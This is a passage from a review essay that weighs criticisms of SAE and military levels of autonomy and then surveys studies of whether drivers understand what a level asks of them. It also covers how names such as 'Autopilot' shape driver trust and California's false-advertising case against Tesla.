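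| Perspectives | Local detail, and the wider picture | Too much data and slow decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term goals, and long-term goals | Cooperation breaks down; groups pass risk or blame to one another |

The task force illustrated these with drones. Planners had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85 around the clock, and it was not unusual for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. The Predator drone gathered so much data that the services needed 30 percent more analysts, yet only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. But automating the Predator's take-offs and landings could have cut its operating costs by 30 percent.

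These figures are good evidence that unmanned aircraft need a lot of people, but weaker evidence against levels, because the task force did not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that did not. It presented its own framework as a candidate for the Pentagon to refine, not as a tested method. The framework helps a programme manager ask better questions, but it would be hard to use as a label, because an operator who wants to know whether to keep watching the screen would have to work that out from a large chart.

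The board and the "seven myths" essay are better read as one school of thought, with long experience of military and aviation systems, than as two independent verdicts. Woods sat on the task force, according to the co-chairs' briefing, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012). The essay also quotes the board at length and praises its work.

### What the Pentagon did instead

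The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) centred on trust and did not use a scale of levels. It required engineers to make a system trustworthy for its missions. It also required that people be able to tell, while the system is in use, whether it is still operating within its competence, so that they can act if it is not. This second requirement is close to a definition of calibrated trust.

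The study listed several obstacles. A machine may sense and reason so differently from its human teammates that they cannot predict it, or it may fail to detect that it has left the conditions its designers assumed. It may also pursue a different goal from theirs, as in several airliner accidents in the 1990s, when the crew were trying to continue an approach to the runway while the flight computer was working to abandon it. Systems that learn add a further difficulty because their behavior changes beyond what the original tests covered.

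The board's remedy covers a system's whole life. Developers would keep testing and simulating the system after it entered service, and "red teams" playing the adversary would attack it at every stage. Operators would train alongside the machine and could consult its training history. The machine would also record the reasoning behind its decisions for later review. The board asked for a method of assigning functions within teams of people and machines, and for modular designs that would let the human role change. A training history would give an operator better grounds for trust than a level could, because it describes how that particular machine was trained. The board did not test whether operators would use one well.

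Defence practice followed this advice only in part. In November 2012, four months after the first report, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. As the Defense Science Board describes it, the directive distinguishes three classes. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects and authorises the targets. A human-supervised weapon engages targets itself, but a person can stop it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without human intervention. These classes still form a scale, but it covers only one function, the use of force, and each step is defined by the person's role. The complaint about rating a whole vehicle therefore does not apply to them.

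The Air Force kept closer to the older approach. In *Autonomous Horizons*, a study from the Air Force chief scientist's office, Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues (2019) still build on the four functions and adjustable levels of Parasuraman and colleagues. They suggest adding intuitive thinking, such as rapid pattern recognition, which the original model neglects. They call the SAE scheme "a start" that needs more work on the subtler aspects of helping a driver. The argument over definitions continued, and Yamada and Schaefer were still asking for a military standard in 2025.

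### The driver as what is left over

The harshest attack on the levels for cars is *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020), by two researchers with a background in aviation and military automation. It begins with Walter Huang, an engineer who died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a motorway barrier in California. Tesla responded that Huang knew its Autopilot system was imperfect and could only have crashed by not paying attention. Canellas and Haga reply that scientists could have predicted such crashes. They blame the SAE levels, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, had adopted.

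They mainly criticize Level 2, the level of automation in all five fatal Tesla crashes they count. By definition, a Level 2 system controls steering and speed, and the driver must perform "the remainder" of the driving task. Engineers call this approach leftover allocation. They automate everything the technology permits and assume a person will do the rest, whether or not the remaining tasks make a sensible job.

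According to Canellas and Haga, a Level 2 driver must watch a system that usually works, judge when it is no longer suitable, and take over all the driving at once. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep up this kind of monitoring for long. With little to do, drivers lose track of what is happening around them, and then an emergency gives them too much to do. They tend to accept what the system does without looking for signs that it is wrong. Their own driving skills fade over months. Canellas and Haga compare the driver to a member of a two-person team in which only the other member has seen the instructions. The driver may have to finish the job without notice and takes all the blame if it fails.

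This is a strong case against asking people to supervise automation without support, but a weaker one against the levels, because a carmaker could have sold the same car with the same duties if J3016 had never existed. Blaming the scheme for a death would require evidence that designers or regulators would have acted differently without it, and Canellas and Haga offer none.

In 2020, Level 2 was the highest level that many American states allowed without formal regulation. A feature's level depends on the maker's stated design intent, so a maker's own description could decide how closely officials looked at a car. The legal scholar William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman have examined this problem. The process doesn't require anyone to check that a driver can do the job the level assigns.

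Canellas and Haga also cite Sheridan, who wrote in 2018 that levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". Sheridan gave NHTSA's categories for cars as a key example of levels that do not suit their context.

### Autonowashing

Companies and journalists sometimes distort trust in a machine by how they describe it, whatever its official level. Liza Dixon named this "autonowashing", after "greenwashing", the practice of exaggerating how environmentally friendly a product is. The definition reproduced in *Why Autonowashing Makes Me MADD* (2020) covers unverified or misleading claims that "misrepresent the appropriate level of human supervision required" by a partly autonomous product. It can also apply when the makers of a fully autonomous system exaggerate what it does reliably.

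Dixon (2020) uses case studies in *Autonowashing* to argue that such claims shape what people think a car can do and, in turn, how they use it. Dixon considers the public's lack of awareness of this one of the most critical problems for calibrating trust. Experiments can test whether particular product names, such as "Autopilot", have this effect.

The idea that companies misrepresent how much supervision their cars need supports critics of levels less than it might seem to. Such an accusation requires knowing how much supervision a car does need, and J3016 provides that information. An advertisement that shows a Level 2 driver reading a book is misleading because Level 2 requires constant supervision. But levels can also make exaggeration more credible. The label "Level 2-plus", which Wendling rejected, sounds like part of the standard and implies that the driver has less to do, although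 the driver's duty is the same.

### The reply that J3016 only describes

Defenders answer most of these criticisms by pointing to the standard's purpose. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) is meant to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", and it imposes no requirements on any system. The summary of the first edition, SAE International's *Automated Driving*, had already called the levels "technical rather than legal". Wendling told SAE International that the committee wants to keep J3016 at the level of a "Constitution" and leave detailed matters to more specialised groups. On this view, J3016 should not be faulted for lacking guidance on designing a good handover, which belongs in other documents.

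SAE International has also changed the text. In September 2026, a new edition of J3016 replaced the April 2021 edition, which used the level names given earlier. The new short descriptions include the person's role. Level 2 was "Partial Driving Automation" and is now described as driver support for steering and speed, "with continual driver supervision necessary" and intervention when needed. Level 3 was "Conditional Driving Automation" and is now described as a system that drives within set limits, with a person who must take over after an alert or an obvious vehicle fault. At Level 4, nobody has to drive to reduce a risk. SAE International warns that these descriptions are meant to make the differences easier to understand and are not the definitions.

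The reply is strongest against the complaint that a machine has no single level. J3016 assigns levels to features, so a car can change level during a trip without contradicting the standard, although the driver still has to notice the change. The board's objection still holds for a drone with several functions running at once under different people.

The new descriptions address the objection that the names mention only the machine, but a narrower form of the complaint about leftover work still holds. SAE International still defines a role by what the design expects of someone, so a driver who can't watch the road for a whole journey still has the role of driver. J3016 describes the job clearly but contains no test of whether a person can do it.

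A disclaimer can't settle whether the levels look like a ranking, because that depends on how people read them, and they are still numbered from 0 to 5. SAE International largely agrees with its critics about the dimensions that a single number hides, and it states that J3016 is not a safety standard.

This defence is sound, but if a level imposes no requirements and measures no performance, a carmaker's announcement that a feature is Level 3 is not evidence that the feature deserves trust. That evidence has to come from tests. The levels are also difficult to present as mere description, because the standard's stated purposes include helping to settle the scope of laws and providing a framework for technical requirements. SAE International did not write those laws, but it did expect others to use its terms.

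### Dropping levels or rewriting them

The critics do not agree on a remedy. The Defense Science Board and Bradshaw and colleagues want designers to stop using levels. Canellas and Haga leave open whether NHTSA should apply its scheme better or replace it.

Others would keep the distinctions but restate them as instructions to a person. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the rule for the lower levels as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". It then sorts trips by what the person will have to do. On one kind of trip, you may have to drive when prompted in order to stay safe, and on another, only to reach your destination. Someone who ignores the prompt might be in danger on the first kind of trip but only late on the second, and knowing this is more useful than knowing a level number. SAE International has been moving in the same direction. Butcher's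 (2021) *SAE refines AD and ADAS level definitions* reported that SAE's 2021 edition began to call Levels 1 and 2 "driver support" systems, and the 2026 descriptions go further.

The two remedies suit different people. An engineer designing a drone can do without a level, since they decide about each function in turn. A driver tempted to glance at a phone needs a short answer about whether they are still driving. "You're still driving" is harder to misread than "Level 2", but only studies of drivers can show whether it keeps them watching the road.

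## Do people understand what a level asks of them?

The case for levels of autonomy depends on drivers learning their duties from the levels, but critics say drivers learn the wrong thing. Researchers have tested what people understand with questionnaires and on public roads.

A driver may not know what a mode requires of them, or may know this but be mistaken about which mode is on. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, separate these two kinds of knowledge, drawing on earlier work by Kurpiers and colleagues. A questionnaire mostly measures knowledge of what the modes require. To find out whether people can keep track of the active mode, researchers have to observe them in a car.

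### Reading the definitions

In *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues report an online survey that 292 drivers completed in July 2018. Each driver read a name and a short definition for six types of automation, in random order. For each type, they ticked the tasks they would still perform themselves: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, and responding in an emergency. They earned a point for each box they correctly ticked or left blank, so scores ran from 0 to 4. SAE International's names and definitions were shown to 111 drivers, and the other 181 read plainer ones that the researchers had written.

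The average score was 2.77, which Seppelt and colleagues call a "low to moderate" understanding. Someone who ticked boxes at random would average 2. People did best at the two ends of the scale, where either the driver or the car does nearly everything, and worse in between.

The plainer wording did not clearly help. It won on two types, lost on two, and made no significant difference on the others.

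| Level | SAE name | Plainer name | Better understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Intervention Technology | SAE |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Assisted Driving | Plainer |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Supervised Driving | No clear difference |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Self-Driving Test Vehicle | Plainer |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Conditional Self-Driving | SAE |
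| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Driverless | No clear difference |

Even this result makes the plainer wording look better than it is, because Seppelt and colleagues tried three sets of plain names and, for each type, compared the best-scoring one with SAE's. The plainer wording's advantage at Level 3 is also doubtful, because SAE's definition describes an ordinary user who must respond when the car prompts them, while the plainer one describes a professional who supervises a test vehicle.

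The two losses are more informative. The plain definition for Level 0 mentions technology that intervenes briefly, such as emergency braking, but not the driver. SAE's definition is clumsier but states that the driver performs the entire task. The plain definition for Level 4 describes a car that does all the driving in limited conditions, such as on highways, again without mentioning the person. It scored 1.62, which is worse than guessing. Some respondents may have been thinking of roads outside those conditions, where they would have to drive. SAE's version states that the user is not expected to respond to a request to intervene. Six comparisons are too few to prove it, but the pattern suggests that a definition has to state the person's job, even when its wording is simple.

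The respondents had a mean age of over 60, because the researchers recruited through the MIT AgeLab and a university transport centre. All of them owned a vehicle and had driven for at least five years. Their scores may not hold for a 25-year-old buying a first car. They also had more information than most buyers, since they read a full definition and not just a phrase like "Level 2".

### What people take "self-driving" to mean

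J.D. Power, an American market research firm, and MIT researchers regularly survey vehicle owners. Owners choose which of seven descriptions most closely defines a "fully automated, self-driving" vehicle. In J.D. Power (2021), 37 percent of owners chose one of the two descriptions counted as correct, which were based on SAE Levels 4 and 5. *Riding into the Future* (Boor, Rizk and colleagues, 2024) gives the full set of answers from 3,000 owners in August 2024. The levels in the table match the descriptions only approximately.

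| Description of a "fully automated, self-driving" vehicle | Nearest level | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Does all the driving in all situations | 5 | 27% |
| Does all the driving in some situations, and the driver never has to take control | 4 | 16% |
| Does most of the driving in some situations, but might ask the driver to take control | 3 | 20% |
| Helps with speed and steering; hands may leave the wheel, but the driver watches the road | 2 | 16% |
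| Helps with speed and steering; hands stay on the wheel and the driver watches the road | 2 | 12% |
| Helps with speed or steering, but not both | 1 | 3% |
| The driver does all the driving | 0 | 6% |

The top two rows total 43 percent, compared with 38 percent in 2023. The latest edition, J.D. Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), reports a figure of 58 percent among 2,898 owners in April 2026. Understanding of this one phrase has therefore improved a good deal in five years.

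Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the question makes no sense. In Streetsblog USA's *We’re Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, he objects that the 2021 survey graded people against J3016 while misusing its terms. J3016 rejects the term "self-driving" because its meaning depends on unstated assumptions. Under the standard, it is also incorrect to call a Level 4 feature "fully automated", so one of the survey's two "right" answers was wrong. Koopman asks what hope the average consumer has if a team of survey, technology and education specialists could not get this right. He admits that he could not write an accessible summary of the levels either.

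His objection would lower the 2024 score from 43 to 27 percent, because only the Level 5 description would count as correct. The other 57 percent would still be wrong, since they chose descriptions in which a person has something left to do. His objection also shows that the survey measures what people think a popular phrase means, which gives little evidence of how they would interpret a level.

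It is also unclear whether a wrong answer is dangerous. An owner who says that the driver of a "self-driving" vehicle must keep watching the road may believe that their own driver-assistance system makes their car self-driving, and trust it too much. Or they may think that every car on sale needs watching, whatever its maker calls it, in which case they will drive safely. Streetsblog USA's *Most Drivers Can't Differentiate AVs and Driver Assistance Tech* reports that only 32 percent of Tesla owners answered correctly in 2021. Tesla sold a product called Full Self-Driving that needed constant attention, so an owner who defined the phrase by that product would have answered incorrectly even though they described their own duty accurately.

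In the 2022 edition, people used the same three terms, "assisted driving", "driver assistance" and "semi-autonomous", for both Level 2 and Level 3, according to *Self-Driving Tech Confuses Consumers* (Hope, 2022). Everyday language therefore does not mark the most important boundary, the point at which the driver may stop watching the road.

Better knowledge has not made people more confident in self-driving vehicles. J.D. Power's index of comfort with them was 39 out of 100 in both 2024 and 2026, while the share of people who could define one rose by 15 percentage points. This is not necessarily a failure, since knowing the definition gives people no reason to think the car drives well. Trust also depended on the stakes. In 2026, 54 percent had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, and 31 percent to transport children.

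*What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports a survey that asked 2,186 British adults directly about these duties. Ipsos ran it in March 2025, in work for the Department for Transport. For a "self-driving car", 57 percent correctly said that it needs either no attention from the person in the driver's seat or only some, meaning that they are ready to take over. Another 31 percent thought it needed full attention, and the rest did not know. Only 31 percent were right about legal responsibility, and 44 percent believed that the person in the driver's seat would bear all of it. Answers also varied with the term used, with 49 percent right about the attention an "autonomous car" needs and 58 percent about a "driverless car". Because Moss and colleagues counted both "no attention" and "some attention" as correct, their figures cannot show whether people can tell Level 3 from Level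 4.

These mistakes make people too cautious. With driver assistance, people made the opposite mistake, and 42 percent underestimated how much attention Tesla's Autopilot needs. Full attention is necessary with Autopilot but not in a self-driving car, yet 35 percent said it was necessary for Autopilot and 31 percent said so for a self-driving car. Many people evidently think both require about the same attention, which is the poor resolution that Lee and See described. It leads people to trust the weaker system too much and the stronger one too little.

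People who felt well informed were often wrong. Among those who said they knew a great deal about self-driving cars, 62 percent underestimated the attention Autopilot needs, compared with 20 percent of those who had not heard of such cars. Part of that gap probably arises because people who know little tend to answer "don't know" instead of guessing. But being confidently wrong is worse than being unsure, since someone who is unsure has a reason to look up the answer before taking their hands off the wheel.

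### On the road with more than one mode

In *Levels of What?*, Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2021) put 20 drivers on real roads around San Francisco Bay in a Volvo that seemed to offer both Level 2 and Level 4. The participants believed the car was a prototype, but a test driver in the back did the automation's work with a concealed steering wheel and pedals, a technique called the "Wizard of Oz" method. The participants were aged 22 to 62, all drove cars with ordinary cruise control, and none worked in the car or technology industries.

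Participants could switch on Level 2 at any time. The car offered Level 4 only in heavy, slow traffic, and gave a minute's notice before handing back control. The researchers explained both modes twice, first in an interview room and then in the car, and let people try the controls. After a drive of about 90 minutes, they asked each person to describe the two systems and how they differed.

All the participants knew that they had to supervise Level 2 constantly and that at Level 4 they could read, text or watch a video. They were less sure who was in control at Level 2. Some described control as shared, and one found it "kind of ambiguous" how much responsibility the system would take. A driver who thinks control is shared may watch the road carefully and still hesitate before correcting the car.

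They were also confused about where each system worked and what it could do. Some had the conditions backwards, thinking Level 2 was for congestion and Level 4 for cruising. Some wrongly believed that the Level 4 system could detect traffic lights and signs, and people named few limits for it overall. These mistakes were fairly harmless in this car because it would not offer Level 4 in the wrong conditions, but they could cause a crash in a car that left the driver to judge the conditions.

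The result is encouraging about whether people understand their duties, but the test was easy. The participants had heard the explanation twice that day, and their duties at Level 2 were the opposite of those at Level 4. Novakazi and colleagues expected more confusion between Levels 2 and 3.

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, tested that combination. In September 2022, 16 drivers in Gothenburg used a similar Volvo with manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3 for about 45 minutes on a city highway, at up to 80 kilometres an hour. They had to keep their hands on the wheel at Level 2 but could let go at Level 3. Level 3 was available for roughly eight minutes in each direction, with four handovers each way. The drivers also tried two designs for the dashboard display.

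Five of the 16 drivers took their hands off the wheel at Level 2, eleven times in all. Three kept their hands on the wheel at Level 3, two of them the whole time it was active. One of the three said, "I am trying to figure out the difference between the two different systems." Holding the wheel unnecessarily is only inconvenient, but letting go at Level 2 makes drivers slower to correct the car's mistakes, which they are responsible for doing at that level.

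Three other drivers did not know which mode they were in after Level 3 ended. The car had switched to manual driving, but two of them expected it to return to Level 2, which they had been using before. This error was rare but may be the most dangerous in the study, because a driver who wrongly thinks Level 2 is on may wait for the car to steer or brake when nothing is controlling it. All three cases came at the driver's first take-over request. Experience might therefore prevent the error, though new owners could still make it.

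Drivers also switched Level 2 off by accident, usually with a pedal, and could not work out why it had stopped. They tried 19 times to start Level 3 where it was not available, even though the researchers had explained that the car would offer it. Most of these attempts happened with one of the two displays, but Kim and colleagues found no sign in the interviews that the other display made the system clearer. The researchers attributed the attempts to trial and error by people who did not understand how the system worked.

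Whether drivers hold the wheel is an imperfect measure of whether they understand the level. Plum and Shi describe a driver at Level 2 who picks up a phone to answer a text. The driver may believe that the car is in a higher mode, or may know the rule and decide to break it. In two of the eleven cases in Gothenburg, the drivers' hands hovered beside the wheel, as if the drivers were testing the car. The number who misunderstood Level 2 may therefore be lower than five. It may also be higher, because a confused driver who holds the wheel out of habit looks like a well-informed one. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by filming the drivers, asking them to think aloud and interviewing them afterwards. Their study had 16 participants, so it can show that these errors happen but not how common they are.

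### Naming the person's role instead

If people struggle most with the middle levels, one solution is to have fewer of them. After seeing that respondents understood the extremes best, Seppelt and colleagues proposed telling people only whether they are "driving", and so responsible for safety, or just "riding". They did not test the idea.

Dividing the levels into "driving" and "riding" works for Level 2, but Level 3 is harder to place. A person reading a book at Level 3 is not driving, but someone told only that they are "riding" might reasonably go to sleep and miss a take-over request.

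To help people understand what a level of automation requires of them, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) uses three roles that describe what the person in the driver's seat does while a given mode is active. Shi explains the scheme in *User-Centered Communication of Automated Driving to Promote Road Safety*.

| Role | Driving mode | What the person must do | SAE levels |
|---|---|---|---|
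| Driver | Assisted | Watch the road, supervise the system and correct it immediately | 1 and 2 |
| User | Automated | Stay ready for a request to take over; other activities are allowed | 3 |
| Passenger | Autonomous | Nothing | 4 and 5 |

On a single trip, someone might be a driver in town, a user in a motorway queue, and a driver again at the exit. Shi says explanations for the public should stress what is new in each role. An assisted driver has to supervise the system as well as drive. A user who is asked to take over should take the time to look around and understand the traffic before switching the system off. International rules give the user at least ten seconds to do this.

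Shi also argues that campaigns should tell people how to use a system and say less about how others misuse it. Research on social norms suggests that people copy what they think is common, so a headline about many drivers treating assisted cars as self-driving could encourage others to do the same. This is plausible, but Shi's evidence comes from behaviour other than the misuse of automated cars, such as using a phone while driving.

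The scheme is fully compatible with J3016, so engineers can keep using the levels. A round table at the German transport ministry has adopted it, as have Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, and ADAC, Germany's largest motoring association. Their support makes drivers more likely to come across the roles, but it is not evidence that drivers understand them.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), an American coalition that had worked on the survey Koopman criticised, takes a similar approach. PAVE's *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* attributes confusion about the levels to their engineering viewpoint, and sorts automation by the driver's practical role. PAVE offers the guide for public discussion, to complement the levels. Koopman has proposed modes of his own, based on who is responsible for driving, for driving safety and for other safety matters. He thinks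 a single picture must be enough to explain any scheme meant for the public.

All these schemes leave something out. Drivers can learn from a role what they must do, but the 20 drivers in California already understood that best. They would not have learned from a role that the Level 4 mode worked only in slow traffic. The errors in Gothenburg are a better argument for roles, because some drivers there were unsure what they had to do.

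### Tests of the role schemes

*An online-survey on user expectations and mental model of automated driving*, by Metz, Wörle and Neukum, comes closest to a direct comparison. In it, 211 people read a description of automated driving based on either the SAE taxonomy or a BASt one, then judged whether statements about automated driving were true. The two groups understood it equally well. Both grasped the basics, but many people in each gave wrong answers about switching the system on and off, when it is available, and how responsibility is split between the system and the driver. This result counts against the three roles only if the BASt description was based on them, rather than on the more technical classification of levels that BASt has also published.

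BASt's own experiment had a more positive result, but it tested something different. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users’ Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, recruited 37 of the institute's employees who did not work in automotive engineering. All 37 first read an explanation of the three roles, then watched short videos of dashboard displays for seven systems and answered questions about what they would have to do.

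Nineteen people saw displays with descriptive system names and brief reminders. For example, the Level 3 system was called "Automated Mode", with a reminder that users could disengage but must remain available to take over. The other 18 saw the same icons and colours, but with names in the style of car advertisements, such as "Ultimate Pilot", and no reminders.

| Measure | Descriptive names and reminders | Advertising-style names |
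|---|---|---|
| Correct about their own role | 73% | 50% |
| Correct about who does the driving | 68% | 53% |
| Correct about how they could behave | 68% | 51% |
| Correct about permitted activities, such as a nap or a film | 53% | 44% (difference not significant) |
| Put all the system names in order of automation | 6 of 19 people | 0 of 18 people |

The clearest gain was for a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Czupi and Shi think people find it counterintuitive to be responsible for driving without holding the wheel, so a reminder to supervise gives them information they would not have guessed.

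The study supports displaying the driver's duty on the dashboard. It cannot show that roles work better than SAE levels, because nobody in it used the levels and both groups had read about the roles. It also cannot separate the effect of the role names from the effect of the reminders. The second group's result is a reason not to rely on the scheme alone. They had just read a clear account of the three roles, yet they named the correct role only half the time when the display did not repeat it. A driver who read the same account in a leaflet a year earlier would probably do no better.

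Understanding of the Level 4 system was fairly low in both groups, although Shi had suggested that the passenger role might be the most intuitive of the three because everyone has been a passenger on a bus or train. Unlike bus passengers, users of the system sit behind the steering wheel, and they may find it hard to believe that they have no duties there. Czupi and Shi suspect that some of their reminders were not clear enough.

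Describing the person's role is sensible, but nobody seems to have shown that it works better than the SAE levels. A fair test would give similar groups either a level number, the SAE definition or a description of their role, then observe what they do on the road with several modes available. American data may improve soon. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Perceptions and Understanding of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Vehicle Automation* (2026) describes a study that runs until mid-2027 and could become a regular survey of knowledge, use and attitudes.

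British officials have tested a simpler distinction, between "assisted" and "automated" driving, for the Highway Code, the country's official guide to road rules. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes interviews with 24 drivers, six learners and four driving instructors who read the draft text. After a careful reading, they generally understood that an automated vehicle differs from one with assistance features and that the driver's responsibilities change with the mode. On first reading, however, a few thought "automated" referred to an automatic gearbox, one person missed the word "not" in the sentence that relieved them of responsibility, and another concluded that they could change seats and go to sleep.

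The interviews also showed that people can understand a rule without accepting it. Almost all interviewees recognised that the text relieved the driver of responsibility for how the vehicle drove itself, but many said they would still keep an eye on the road. Many assumed the car would hand back control in an emergency, which would make it foolish to look away. The draft provided only for "sufficient warning", and interviewees wanted to know how many seconds that meant.

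## Do product names change what people trust a system to do?

Few drivers read the definition of a level. They see product names, which carmakers choose to sell cars, in advertisements, on order forms, in dashboard menus and, as Kim and colleagues found, in the owner's manual. A name could therefore mislead drivers about what the formal level requires of them, especially at Level 2, where every system needs constant supervision.

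### Five names for one level

In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) tested whether names matter with a 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers. Interviewers asked each driver about two names picked at random from five Level 2 systems: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Audi and Acura's Traffic Jam Assist. Drivers heard only the name, with no carmaker or description, and then said which activities would be safe while the system was on.

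The name "Autopilot" made drivers most likely to say that each activity was safe. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reports that 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each other name. InsideEVs' *IIHS*, a news report on the survey, gives 33 percent for ProPilot Assist and 27 percent for Super Cruise. Substantially more people also thought that Autopilot made it safe to look at the scenery, read a book, text or talk on a phone. Six percent thought they could take a nap with Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the other systems.

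About 800 people answered for each name, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than five percentage points on the hands-off question, and the actual gap was at least 15 points. The nap figures come from far fewer people, around 50 for Autopilot, but they differ in the same direction.

People who knew only the names also misjudged which system was safest to use hands-free. Four of the five systems warned drivers whose hands left the wheel. Super Cruise did not, because Cadillac designed it for hands-free driving and used a camera to check that the driver was looking ahead. "Safe" was therefore the most defensible answer for Super Cruise, yet only 27 percent gave it. Respondents trusted Autopilot too much on this point and, if anything, trusted Super Cruise too little.

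Teoh's design shows that people judge systems at the same level differently when they hear different names. It cannot show that stating the level would have guided them better, because no group heard "Level 2" instead of a name. "Autopilot" had also been in the news for years by 2018, and some people must have recognised it as Tesla's. Their answers may reflect what they had heard about Tesla as well as what the word suggests. If so, renaming the system would not remove the effect at once.

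### What single words suggest

Two online surveys focused on the words themselves. In *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation* (Nees, 2018), drivers rated who 13 common terms implied was responsible for steering, for accelerating and braking, and for monitoring. The scale ran from 1 (the human driver is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is entirely responsible).

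Separate ratings for the three tasks are useful because a good term for a Level 2 system should score high on the first two and low on monitoring. A term that scored 5 on all three would suggest that the car helps to keep watch, a dangerous belief at Level 2. Nees found several terms whose ratings did not match their technical definitions, the real abilities of the systems with those names, or both.

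However, the word "responsible" makes some of these ratings hard to interpret. A driver who rates steering as 1 may think the system does not steer, or may know that it does but mean that the driver is to blame if it steers badly. Nees presents the findings as exploratory.

Abraham and colleagues (2017), in *What's in a Name*, asked how much automation people expected from the names of driver-assistance features. People expected less from names that contained "Cruise", perhaps because ordinary cruise control has been familiar for decades. That would help explain Super Cruise's modest score in Teoh's survey. People were also unsure whether "Assist" meant that the system assisted the driver or that the driver assisted the system.

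Replacing brand names with official terms might not end the confusion over "Assist", because the official terms use similar words. SAE International calls Level 1 "Driver Assistance", and the German and British schemes for the public both use "assisted" for systems that the driver must supervise. These words are less misleading than "Autopilot", but drivers may still need to be told that they are the ones driving.

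All three surveys measured first impressions based on little or no other information. They are good evidence about people browsing a carmaker's website or borrowing a friend's car. They are weaker evidence about owners, who have also had a salesperson's explanation, a manual, dashboard warnings and months of driving, any of which might correct the impression or make it worse.

### Owners judge by more than the name

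IIHS later surveyed about 600 car owners, roughly 200 for each of three of these systems. Vice reported how many were comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving, though none of the vehicles were. The systems rank in a different order in these results than in Teoh's figures.

| System | People who heard only the name: hands-off driving is safe | Owners: comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving |
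|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 48% | 42% |
| ProPilot Assist | 33% | 12% |
| Super Cruise | 27% | 53% |

The two columns report answers to different questions, so the percentages in a row are not directly comparable. But if the name were the main influence on owners, Super Cruise should not have moved from last place to first. Owners who drive for an hour without touching the wheel have daily experience of a car that seems to drive itself, which probably influences them more than a modest name does. The three cars may also attract different kinds of buyers. With 200 owners of each system, the gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot is only slightly larger than chance could produce, but both are far ahead of ProPilot Assist.

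Owners' reports of their own behavior are more reassuring, but only partly. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021) surveyed drivers of Level 2 cars online for *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*. On a scale from 1 to 5, the drivers averaged 4.41 for trusting the car to keep its speed and its distance from the car ahead, 4.34 for monitoring it most of the time, and only 2.27 for engaging in other activities. Yet more of them reported texting, choosing music or looking at the landscape with the automation on than when driving manually.

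These drivers reported their own behavior, and people tend to understate habits they know are risky. If their answers are roughly right, many drivers knew they had to supervise the system and let their attention slip anyway. A more accurate name would not help them much, because they already understood their duty.

### Opinion in 2026

The most recent survey to touch on the subject covers advertising in general rather than product names. Economist Enterprise questioned 5,135 road users and 1,022 transport professionals in ten countries, and Brembo, an Italian brake maker, paid for the work. *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that 30 percent of the professionals named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of road-safety problems, and two-thirds thought that advertising overstated what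 the systems can do.

The professionals work in policy, infrastructure, manufacturing and technology, so their view of advertising deserves some weight. But that view is still an opinion about drivers, and the survey did not compare people who had seen an exaggerated advertisement with people who had not.

China Daily's *Survey reveals smart mobility trust gap* (2026) reported the Chinese results of the same survey in August. It found that 94 percent of Chinese road users feel safe in their everyday travel, and put the gap between their confidence and the professionals' assessment of safety at 80 percentage points. Everyday travel includes buses, pavements and other people's driving, so the gap could be a sign of overtrust but is weak evidence of whether someone would read a message while a Level 2 system steers. The respondents were hardly complacent, since 85 percent supported stricter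 measures such as lower speed limits and more speed cameras.

The stakes are high in China because many people now have these systems. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) cites the industry ministry's figure that 70 percent of new passenger cars in 2026 have combined driver assistance, the Chinese term for Level 2 systems. More than 30 percent have a version that follows a navigation route.

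### California against "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to The Drive, a motoring site, the complaint also cited Tesla telling drivers that all they had to do was get in and tell the car where to go. The case therefore concerned Tesla's descriptions of the system as well as its names, and a customer misled by the website might have been misled by the descriptions rather than the names.

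According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), Tesla's lawyers defended the company by pointing to numerous disclosures that drivers must actively supervise the features. They also argued that "capability" described what the cars would be able to do after future software updates. The company said its marketing was protected speech and that no customer had come forward to complain about "Autopilot".

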